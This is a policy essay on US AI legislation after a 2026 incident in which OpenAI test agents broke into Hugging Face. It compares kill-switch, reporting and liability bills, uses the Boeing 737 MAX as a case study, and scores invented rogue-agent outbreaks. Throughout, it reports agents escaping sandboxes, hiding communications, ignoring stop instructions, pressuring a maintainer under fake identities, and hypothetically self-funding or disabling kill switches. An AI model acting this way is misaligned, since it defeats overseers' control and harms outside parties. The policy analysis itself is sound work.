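American lawmakers had many AI proposals before anyone outside OpenAI knew about its agents. In June, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described an "unusually active few weeks" that included an Illinois bill, a White House executive order on AI security and a long federal draft.

Two states had already passed AI safety laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, gives them 15 days to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither law helped much in July, because the attack probably fell below their reporting thresholds, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt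 and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

The quickest response in Congress was a bill written before the attack was public. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. They cited the attack in announcing it, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. But the posted text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

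Another reason they gave was that the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The idea of requiring a kill switch is older. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models.

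The Kill Switch Act covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from selling access to AI systems, if the systems took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to suspend users' access and shut a system down. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime and could be fined up to $20 million a day for refusing.

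### Where the larger bills came from

Drafting of the FRONTIER Act also began before OpenAI's admission. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the bill. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives 23 July as the date of introduction, while the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the bill was released on Tuesday, which was 21 July, the day of the admission. Either date is too soon after the admission for so long a bill to have been written from scratch.

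Most of it came from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. That draft already covered published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits and limits on state laws, and it counted "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident. Trahan told reporters on 9 June that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

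Her July version was shorter and in some ways stricter. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours. OpenAI's agents probably didn't prompt that change, since New York's law already used 72 hours and the timing suggests that the sponsors had settled on it before the incident.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes some of its wording from the state laws. Its clause on models that deceive their developers is almost identical to California's. California's law counts loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, but the federal bill drops that condition.

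In return, FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. Campaigners objected, as senators had in the argument over oil spills, and Trahan has since shifted her position as the House did in 1989. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a December comparison of the main bills, reports that her revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of that version, so Trahan may have lost a Republican ally by dropping the clause, although the two are still talking.

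Two further proposals came out in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as turning the Trump administration's current practice into law. The act would rely on licensed private organisations to check models, an idea also in the June draft.

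The SAFE AI Act contains more new proposals. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

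| Measure | First public version or dated draft | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft of 2 June 2026 | Introduced in July, since revised; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft of 13 July 2026 | Introduced in July; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of 19 November 2026 | Discussion draft |
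| MONITOR Act | Early December 2026 | Introduced; not law |

Having bills ready let Congress introduce them within two days, but they have not got much further. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had no timetable for votes on its own bills, which included another kill switch bill from the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Politics looks like the missing condition, as it was after Deepwater Horizon, though the change of majority in January could alter that.

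Companies can also have drafts ready. In October, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than FRONTIER. He fears that passing it would close the policy window, because Congress might then consider the matter settled. Kingdon's advice to have a proposal waiting works equally well for people who want a weak law.

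### Do the bills fit what went wrong?

A proposal written before an incident addresses an earlier concern, and the incident may involve a different problem. The July attack arose from a poorly contained and monitored test, mainly of a prototype OpenAI did not plan to release, and the company had no clear duty to report it.

| Bill | Main provision | How well it fits the July attack |
|---|---|---|
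| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut models down | Poorly, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew about them |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Incident reports, audits and emergency orders | Fairly well on reporting, less well on prevention |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Poorly, because the prototype was for internal use |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing before internal use, and liability to outsiders | Best, although the agents escaped during a test |

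The mismatch is most striking in the Kill Switch Act, because its sponsors said it addressed the problems the incident had caused. The bill defines a "covered incident" as one that happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for weaknesses. Since OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* warns that the attack might not have qualified for a shutdown order. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* says the bill does not cover the attack at all.

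HotHardware's reading may be too strong. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in "a controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs when they broke into Hugging Face. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended at that point. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exception still applied. The exception made sense for its original purpose, because testers try to provoke bad behaviour and a developer that had to report every success might test less. The drafters apparently didn't consider a test that harmed someone outside it.

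The required switch would not have helped much either. Someone has to decide to use it, and for more than a week nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to. It would also fall short if a model spread to outside systems, because a developer can shut off only the copies it runs itself. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models might disable the switch or hide their intentions to avoid triggering it.

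FRONTIER fits better, mainly because it dropped California's condition that somebody must be hurt. The LessWrong post interprets the bill's loss-of-control clause as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, whatever damage it does, though the post's author is not a lawyer. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a regulator or court would have to decide what it means. An outside audit might also have found OpenAI's monitoring inadequate, if the company had promised better monitoring in its published framework.

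The emergency powers in FRONTIER cover models that a company uses only internally, so the prototype would not have been exempt on that ground. But the Commerce Secretary could use them only against an imminent risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents came nowhere near causing that. Using the powers would have required arguing that the same agents might do so next, and OpenAI had already shut them down by the time the government heard of them.

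Moran separately introduced a narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that deals with the reporting gap more directly. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) says it would require developers of the most advanced models to report security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) dates Moran's reporting proposal to June, so an older bill could fit the incident better than the one that got the attention. However, it would not have made OpenAI notice its agents any sooner, because companies can only report incidents they have found.

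Of the four bills in the table, only SAFE and MONITOR were written entirely after the July attack, and SAFE reflects it most clearly. Under SAFE, Hugging Face could have claimed its costs from OpenAI without proving carelessness, depending on how Congress wrote the final liability rules. Government evaluators working inside the company might have noticed that nobody was watching the agents. But SAFE requires tests before a company puts a model to use, and in July the danger came from the test itself, so the bill's standards would have to cover how companies run tests as well as which models pass them. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

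Drafting a bill before an incident saves time, but a bill drafted afterwards can fit the incident better. Lieu and Moran could introduce a bill within two days because they had already written it for another purpose. The sponsors of SAFE had four months of reports and hearings to learn from, but published their outline after the first wave of attention had passed. Congress can also combine the two approaches, as it did in 1938, when it used an old bill for most of the law and a new one for the part that the deaths had shown to be missing.

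A bill that wouldn't have prevented the incident can still be a good one. Requiring proof that drugs work would not have stopped thalidomide, but the requirement became one of the foundations of modern drug regulation. A power to order shutdowns might likewise be useful in a later incident. The danger is that legislators will pass it, tell voters they have dealt with runaway agents, and leave developers' test environments unchanged.

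All the federal bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu and Moran could easily repair theirs then by limiting the exception for testing to cases in which the model stays inside the test.

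## Does an incident have to be the first of its kind?

A common view is that the first disaster of its kind has the most influence because it surprises people, while later ones feel routine. Others think officials usually dismiss a first incident as a fluke and act only when something similar happens again.

Several findings suggest that surprising incidents have more effect. Slovic argued that an accident with an unfamiliar technology changes people's view of the risk more than another train wreck does, and Downs thought people get bored with a problem. The European Council was less likely to discuss a disaster in a country where disasters were common. Birkland adds that specialists who are used to disasters learn little from a new one, except perhaps about some detail.

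The case for repetition goes back to Kingdon's remark that a second event can make a fluke look like a trend. Birkland illustrates it with the anthrax attacks that began within weeks of 11 September 2001. The timing made both attacks more unsettling, though it wasn't clear that anything else linked them. In March, Krueger (2026) made the same argument about AI in *Rogue AI is already here*. He called one incident "a curiosity" but three in three weeks "a pattern". The three recent cases he listed included an agent that kept deleting a Meta safety director's emails after she told it to stop.

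### The crash that looked like a one-off

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing hadn't told pilots about the software. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Each time the pilots corrected the dive, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

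On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, ordered airlines to adopt a procedure for pilots to follow if this happened. The order didn't mention MCAS, and neither did a bulletin Boeing had sent the day before. Boeing began to redesign the software, and the MAX kept flying.

In December FAA staff estimated that without a redesign, a fleet of 4,800 planes would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, or about one every two years. The estimate appears in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a highly critical report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It was a weaker reason to ground the plane than it may seem, because the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, when only a few hundred of the planes would be in service. If every plane carried the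 same risk each year, the chance of another crash before July was only about 2%.

The estimate also assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. Boeing had reason to doubt this, because in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the problem in a simulator, compared with the four seconds in FAA guidance, and had judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. On 14 February 2019 the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, and his colleagues told two senior members of the committee that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

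Less than a month later, on 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March China, Britain, France and several other countries had grounded the MAX, but that evening the FAA said it had no basis for doing so.

The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials that the two planes' flight paths matched. Investigators had also found a part in the Ethiopian wreckage indicating that the wing flaps were up, as they must be for MCAS to operate. Bahrami told the FAA's acting head that they had to ground the fleet. The agency did so that afternoon, and US airlines could not fly the MAX again until November 2020.

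### From two crashes to a law

The House committee opened its investigation within days of the Ethiopian crash. It held five hearings and collected about 600,000 pages of records. The House passed a bill on 17 November 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. President Trump signed the final law on 27 December, 26 months after the Lion Air crash and 21 months after the Ethiopian one.

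The law was a substantial reform. The FAA had long let Boeing employees do much of its certification work, and the law tightened the agency's supervision of them and banned undue pressure on them. It also required aircraft makers to set up formal systems for managing safety risks. Manufacturers had to disclose critical safety information, and whistleblowers gained new protection (Shepardson, 2020).

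It also reversed the direction of policy. Weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress had passed a law telling the FAA to speed up certification, partly by delegating as much as it could. The 2020 law repealed two of the earlier law's main provisions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Comprehensive Aircraft Certification Reform Legislation Advances to President’s Desk* quotes Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman at the time, as saying Congress had drafted the new law "in direct response" to information from the crashes.

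This is strong evidence that a first disaster may not be enough, because the plane, the fault and the regulator were the same in both crashes. But the crashes differed in other ways. Eight of the people who died in the Ethiopian crash were American, and foreign regulators embarrassed the FAA by acting first. Democrats had also taken control of the House in January 2019, between the crashes, although the Republican Senate supported the law too.

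The Ethiopian crash mattered partly because it cast doubt on the FAA's response to the Lion Air crash. The FAA had in effect promised that a reminder to pilots would keep the plane safe until Boeing changed the software, and the Ethiopian crew crashed while that instruction was in force. Given the FAA's own estimate, a second crash so soon was either extraordinary bad luck or a sign that its assumptions were wrong. In a sense, that made the second crash more surprising than the first. An unrelated crash of another model that March would not have contradicted the FAA.

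### Getting used to disasters

The best recent evidence that repetition makes people less responsive comes from a 2026 paper on hurricanes, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*. It argues that the COVID-19 pandemic brought so much information, falsehood and political conflict that later disasters, and the stories advocates tell about them, affect the public less, which it calls narrative numbing. The researchers used Google Trends to measure public interest over a one-year period in 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and had not recovered afterwards.

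The comparison covers only six storms in each period, and interest in a hurricane depends on its strength and where it lands. A few famous storms in the earliest group could account for much of the difference.

Another explanation for the fall during the pandemic is that COVID-19 crowded out other news. CU Boulder (2020) reported that Google searches for a dozen other issues fell as coverage of the virus grew. In a Gallup poll from that period, 2% of Americans called climate change the country's most important problem, down from 5% the previous December, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Fading attention to environmental issues may have a lasting impact* (2020). The virus can't explain why interest in hurricanes stayed low later, but other news might have crowded them out by then.

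The hurricane study is also weaker evidence for the importance of novelty than it seems. None of the 18 storms was the first of its kind, so the study can't show that first events have more influence. And if the pandemic made people less responsive to disasters in general, they might also respond less to a completely new kind, such as a first rogue AI outbreak.

Repetition doesn't always dull interest, either. Letters to newspapers about gun laws became more common in quiet periods as mass shootings continued. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* summarises a 2026 book in which Amber Boydstun and colleagues compared pairs of similar events where only one led to a week or more of very heavy coverage. They concluded that a dramatic event needs "fuel", which includes similar stories in recent news, and "oxygen", meaning space in the news and attention from people outside it. The researchers knew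 which event in each pair had received the heavy coverage, which may have made it easy to find explanations that fitted. Still, their comparisons are evidence against the idea that only the first event of its kind can attract that much attention. George Floyd's killing by Minneapolis police in 2020 was far from the first of its kind, but 29 states enacted at least some policing reforms after it.

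Repetition probably helps reform when it settles a dispute about the cause, and reduces interest when everybody already expected more of the same. The Ethiopian crash changed minds because people had been able to believe that the Lion Air crash would not happen again. A second hurricane doesn't have that effect, since everybody already knows that hurricanes recur.

### The AI incidents that faded

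The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was not the first serious incident involving AI agents. Digital Spirits' early August newsletter essay, *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, lists four earlier ones that, by its account, officials mostly ignored.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. The report made front pages. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. By the new year most people had stopped paying attention.

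Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities. AI did about 75% of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. In a related attack on a water utility, Claude identified the systems that control physical equipment and planned a way in, though the attackers had not set out to reach them. The essay calls this the largest warning of all.

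Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to Digital Spirits, the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, disclosed that the model had broken out of a restricted test environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without being told to.

On 1 July the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, which it thought was the first recorded ransomware operation in which an AI agent carried out the whole attack. Few people outside specialist publications noticed.

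"Ignored" may be too strong a word for the official response. The White House order on AI security and the forced shutdown of two Anthropic models both came before OpenAI's admission. Some officials were evidently worried about what the models could do, even if none of the four incidents became a political event by itself.

The Hugging Face break-in became a focusing event. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The attorneys general called the incident "unprecedented and alarming".

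### Who tells the story

Digital Spirits suggests that presentation probably explains most of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose opinions on AI carry weight, said publicly that the summer's incidents mattered. By contrast, Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep in a long document and never issued a dedicated alert about the Mexican attacks. The details of those attacks came from less well-known security firms.

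Some experimental evidence suggests that directing people's attention to a problem makes it seem worse. CU Boulder describes experiments in which researchers subtly drew participants' attention to some issues and away from others. A few glances, each lasting a few seconds, made an issue seem more severe and made participants more willing to act on it. But a company's announcement isn't much like a glance in a laboratory, and the researchers didn't study the effect of who is speaking.

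The essay's first example is a problem for its argument, because the subject faded even though Anthropic published a prominent report on the Chinese group and newspapers covered it. An announcement from a leading company therefore isn't enough to keep attention on a subject. The table compares the explanations, using the essay's account of the earlier incidents.

| Incident | Did people direct the attack? | Were outsiders attacked? | Did a leading AI company publicise it? |
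|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state group | Yes | Yes | Yes, prominently |
| Mexican agencies | Yes | Yes | Not in a dedicated alert |
| Mythos escape | No | None reported | Only in a long technical document |
| JadePuffer | Apparently not in detail | Apparently | No |
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes, prominently |

The lack of a human attacker probably helped the Hugging Face incident draw attention. When criminals or spies use an AI model, people can blame them and treat the model as a tool. They couldn't do that here, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. But the Mythos escape had no human attacker either, and it got little attention.

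A named victim can't be the whole explanation. Mexico's tax authority is better known in its country than Hugging Face is in most places, and the theft from it did far more harm. But Hugging Face is based in the United States, so the attack on it was of more direct concern to American officials, and the company had published its own account. The Mythos escape had no known victim.

JadePuffer is the closest match to the Hugging Face break-in, because in both cases the agents apparently worked without close direction. OpenAI, a famous developer, accepted responsibility for the break-in, whereas whoever was behind JadePuffer was still at large in August. This comparison fits an argument about blame as well as it fits the essay's argument about authority, since legislators could write to OpenAI but had nobody to write to about JadePuffer.

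Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had carried out the entire attack, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The victim and the apparent lack of a human operator were therefore public for five days before OpenAI's admission on 21 July, but politicians began to cite the attack only after that date. Five days is a short time, and OpenAI's statement combined authority, blame and a new fact about the test, so it is hard to say what made the difference.

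Digital Spirits suggests that the incident's technical seriousness may also help explain why Congress and the attorneys general singled out OpenAI. The company's model found and used a previously unknown software flaw, which Digital Spirits considers new and noteworthy.

### Did earlier cases add up?

The earlier incidents may also have prepared people to take this one seriously, even though each had faded from attention. Krueger was already calling such incidents a pattern four months before the break-in, and reporters and congressional staff may have remembered some of them.

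More cases came out soon after OpenAI's admission. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins by checking 141,006 of its test runs, and that the earliest was in April. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported 17 unauthorised actions by agents in its tests. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

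These disclosures made it harder to treat the break-in as one company's bad luck. But they can't explain why politicians took an interest in July, before any of the disclosures had come out. In their letter, the attorneys general cited warning signs inside OpenAI, but they called the attack unprecedented and didn't describe it as the latest in a series. The earlier incidents may have influenced specialists, but officials were reacting to something they thought was new.

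### What "first" has to mean

Whether an incident is actually the first of its kind seems to matter very little. Historians and engineers can usually find a precedent that the public hasn't heard of. The malfunction at Three Mile Island closely resembled an earlier one at Davis-Besse. An OpenAI agent had breached the Australian Medicare portal in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company knew.

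Being the first incident that people notice matters more than being the first to happen, which helps explain how the attorneys general could call the break-in unprecedented. But being the first noticed isn't enough to bring reform. The Lion Air crash drew worldwide attention, and the FAA still let the MAX keep flying.

A better definition of "first" is the first incident to disprove an assurance that officials and the public had accepted. The Ethiopian crash disproved the FAA's claim that pilots could manage the fault. OpenAI's admission showed that a leading developer could lose control of its own agents during a test and not notice for a week. The Mexican attacks did much more harm, but they mainly confirmed people's existing belief that criminals misuse new tools.

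This definition is easy to abuse, because after any reform someone can look back and find an assurance that the incident broke. The September incident at OpenAI is also a counterexample, because it broke the company's recent assurance of tighter controls but led mainly to another voluntary pause.

A fair test would require listing the current assurances before the next incident. For example, OpenAI says that staff can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. If agents kept working for an hour after staff ordered them to stop, that would disprove a claim that regulators may now be relying on. Another escape from a poorly sealed test would probably surprise people less, because few still believe that such tests are secure.

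Someone would also have to show that the new incident had the same cause as an earlier one. Boeing could do this in a single meeting because it had flight data from both crashes. Investigators of AI agent incidents would need logs from the first incident that are detailed enough to compare with those from the second. The outside review of the July attack covered only one week, so regulators who want to compare incidents should require developers to keep full logs.

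## Which kinds of rogue AI outbreak would be likely to bring reform?

No rogue AI outbreak had come to light by early December 2026. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) noted that agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but that a full escape was still hypothetical. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technologies, describes what a full escape might involve. An agent would get itself running on hardware its developer doesn't control, either by paying for it or by using it unnoticed. It could then spread by hacking more machines or getting hold of money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be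 able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, though some other experts find that far-fetched.

An outbreak could also have started without anyone noticing. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. OpenAI admits that one of its teams saw signs of the agents' message board and of forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand what was happening, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

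Outsiders know even less. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company's public list had 19 cases in mid-October, though the two totals may cover different things.

### Eight criteria for a warning shot

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong proposes eight criteria for judging whether a warning shot would work. Its writers want governments to stop developers from building more capable general AI, so their standard for success is high. The table compares their criteria with the five features discussed so far.

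| Criterion | What it requires | Closest of the five features |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | None |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | None |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Vivid harm |
| Sudden | People feel its effects within a short period | None, though suddenness is part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them reconsider | Novelty |
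| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it, rightly or wrongly | Clear blame, in part |
| Provoking backlash | It turns people against further AI development | None |
| Response available | A well-formed policy exists and has well-placed supporters | Ready-made proposals |

Identifiable victims aren't on the list, although a dead patient or a ruined pensioner would presumably make an event more visceral.

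The attribution criterion is easier to meet than a requirement for clear blame, because people could be certain that AI had caused an outbreak without knowing which company to hold responsible. But an incident can fail to meet even this criterion. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and AI's role was unconfirmed when the essay was written.

The backlash criterion is stricter than any of the five features. After a Chinese state group used Claude Code in its cyberattacks in 2025, Anthropic argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defending computers. The essay predicts that this argument will win after most cyberattacks, so that fear of AI leads to more spending on AI. That outcome would fail the essay's standard, but it could still allow reform in the narrower sense of a binding rule, because a legislator who wants more AI in hospitals can still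 vote to make developers report accidents.

Timeliness is the most useful addition to the five features. Those five may help predict whether a law will pass, but even an excellent law could come after agents had spread too widely for anyone to remove them.

The essay grades AI-caused pandemics, several military uses of AI, and cyberattacks on infrastructure as pass, uncertain or fail on each criterion except the availability of a response. It leaves rogue AI systems to future work.

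### Three invented outbreaks

The three outbreaks below are made up, and they differ in who gets hurt and whether anyone can trace the agents.

In the petty theft case, agents rent servers and use a commercial AI model through customer accounts opened with stolen card details. Over four months they take about $5 from each of 400,000 people. The model's developer eventually recognises that the agents are using it and closes the accounts. Nobody finds out who launched the agents.

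In the hospital case, agents spread through a hospital network's computers, and its hospitals cancel operations and turn ambulances away for nine days. Three patients die, and their families talk to reporters. Investigators trace the agents to a model that one company was testing.

In the ownerless case, agents run on a model whose weights anyone can download. They pay for their servers by doing small online jobs under false names. Researchers find some of them and publish a rough count, which rises slowly over eight months. Nobody knows who started them, and nobody has shown that they have hurt anyone.

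| Case | Identifiable victims | Vivid harm | Clear blame | Ready-made proposals | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (real, for reference) | No: the main victim was a company | Partly: little damage, but a gripping story | Yes: OpenAI admitted responsibility | Partly: bills existed, but most fitted badly | Yes: a leading developer lost control for a week |
| Petty theft | Partly: many real people, each with a small loss | Partly: an odd charge on a bank statement | Partly: people know the developer but not who launched the agents | Partly: drafts cover developers' reports but not banks' | Partly: new to specialists, but it looks like card fraud |
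| Hospital | Yes: three named patients | Yes: diverted ambulances and cancelled operations | Yes: one company's model | Yes: a draft would make developers liable to outsiders | Yes: the first deaths from agents nobody directed |
| Ownerless agents | No: nobody has come forward | No: a number on a chart | No: no known owner | Partly: an old proposal on cloud customers | Partly: nobody can switch them off, but people would get used to that |

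These ratings are organized judgements, not a validated forecast, because nobody has scored a large set of past incidents this way and checked which ones led to new rules. A different reader could reasonably change several cells. Most incidents lead to no binding rule, so even a row full of "yes" is not a prediction that Congress will act.

### Petty theft would favour reporting duties

The total stolen would be about $2 million, or 1/500 of the $1 billion threshold at which the state laws treat financial damage as catastrophic. Banks would probably refund most of the money, and few people would spend years lobbying for a law after getting their $5 back.

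The obvious gap would be that nobody had combined the evidence. A bank would have seen some disputed charges, a cloud company some unpaid bills, and the developer some strange accounts. Any of them might have dismissed its part of the evidence as ordinary fraud. A duty to report suspected agents to one office would close this gap, and it would cost companies little compared with liability or a ban.

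Reporting is also the measure for which legislators could most easily use an existing proposal. A year before the July attack, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, already includes a reporting duty and sets lighter or heavier requirements according to a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But the act covers AI developers, so legislators would have to add the banks and cloud companies.

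The most likely outcome is still no new law. Police and banks already deal with card fraud, and officials could treat the thefts as more of it. An outbreak that stole the same amount by taking $500 each from 4,000 elderly people would probably cause much more trouble for the developer, because those victims would have a reason to appear at a hearing.

### A hospital shutdown would favour liability

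The hospital case looks like the best candidate because it was designed to have every feature. It is less obvious which rule it would produce.

Bereaved families would sue, and the first argument would be about who pays, which favours a liability rule such as the one in the SAFE AI Act. Licensing is the next possibility. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime and FRONTIER as the least prescriptive of the three main bills. But as in July, an approval needed only before release would come too late for a model that escaped during testing.

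Congress would probably consider a kill switch too. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported one for models that "go rogue". But his party loses control of the committee in January, and the switch would not stop any copies on other people's computers.

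The company could weaken even this case by accepting that its agents broke in but denying that they killed anyone. In 2020 a woman died after ransomware led a hospital in Düsseldorf to turn her ambulance away, but German prosecutors could not show that the delay had caused her death.

The company could also blame the hospital's old software. Officials might then tighten security rules for hospitals, as they did for pipelines, and leave developers alone. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks around the world. Congress questioned CrowdStrike at a hearing but passed no law in response that year, even though the company was known to be responsible within hours. That may be because no one had named patients who died as a result, or because Congress finds it hard to legislate about software.

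Finally, AI companies would fight a liability rule much harder than a reporting duty. None of the five features measures the strength of opposition, though opposition helped defeat the drilling safety bill after Deepwater Horizon.

### Ownerless agents would probably bring nothing at first

If the rogue agents had no known owner, legislators would have no company to summon to a hearing. The state laws and main federal bills are mostly about large developers, and the developer that published the model's weights might be foreign and know nothing about the agents.

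The obvious alternative would be to regulate cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. This outbreak would probably produce, at most, a version of that rule that covers all customers and requires providers to report suspicious agents.

Legislators could instead require a licence to publish the weights of powerful models. That would come too late for weights already in circulation, and the companies that organised within three days in July to defend open models would do so again. Supporters of licensing might also struggle to show that a particular release had caused the outbreak.

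A slow pace could also make reform harder. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would make quiet outbreaks more likely than a sudden hospital shutdown. If the count rises only a little each week, legislators may never have an obvious moment to act. It could pass a round number, as COVID-19 deaths did, but that would prompt action only if people cared about the number.

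This kind of outbreak would be the least likely of the three to bring reform, and it could eventually become the most dangerous. If the agents switched to better models as companies published them, they could move from harmless odd jobs to something dangerous after most people had stopped paying attention.

### What the Hugging Face break-in favours

The real case favours reporting duties and outside audits. On 16 September, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations cited the summer's incidents in a letter to Senate leaders, posted by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, and they wanted states to keep the right to go further.

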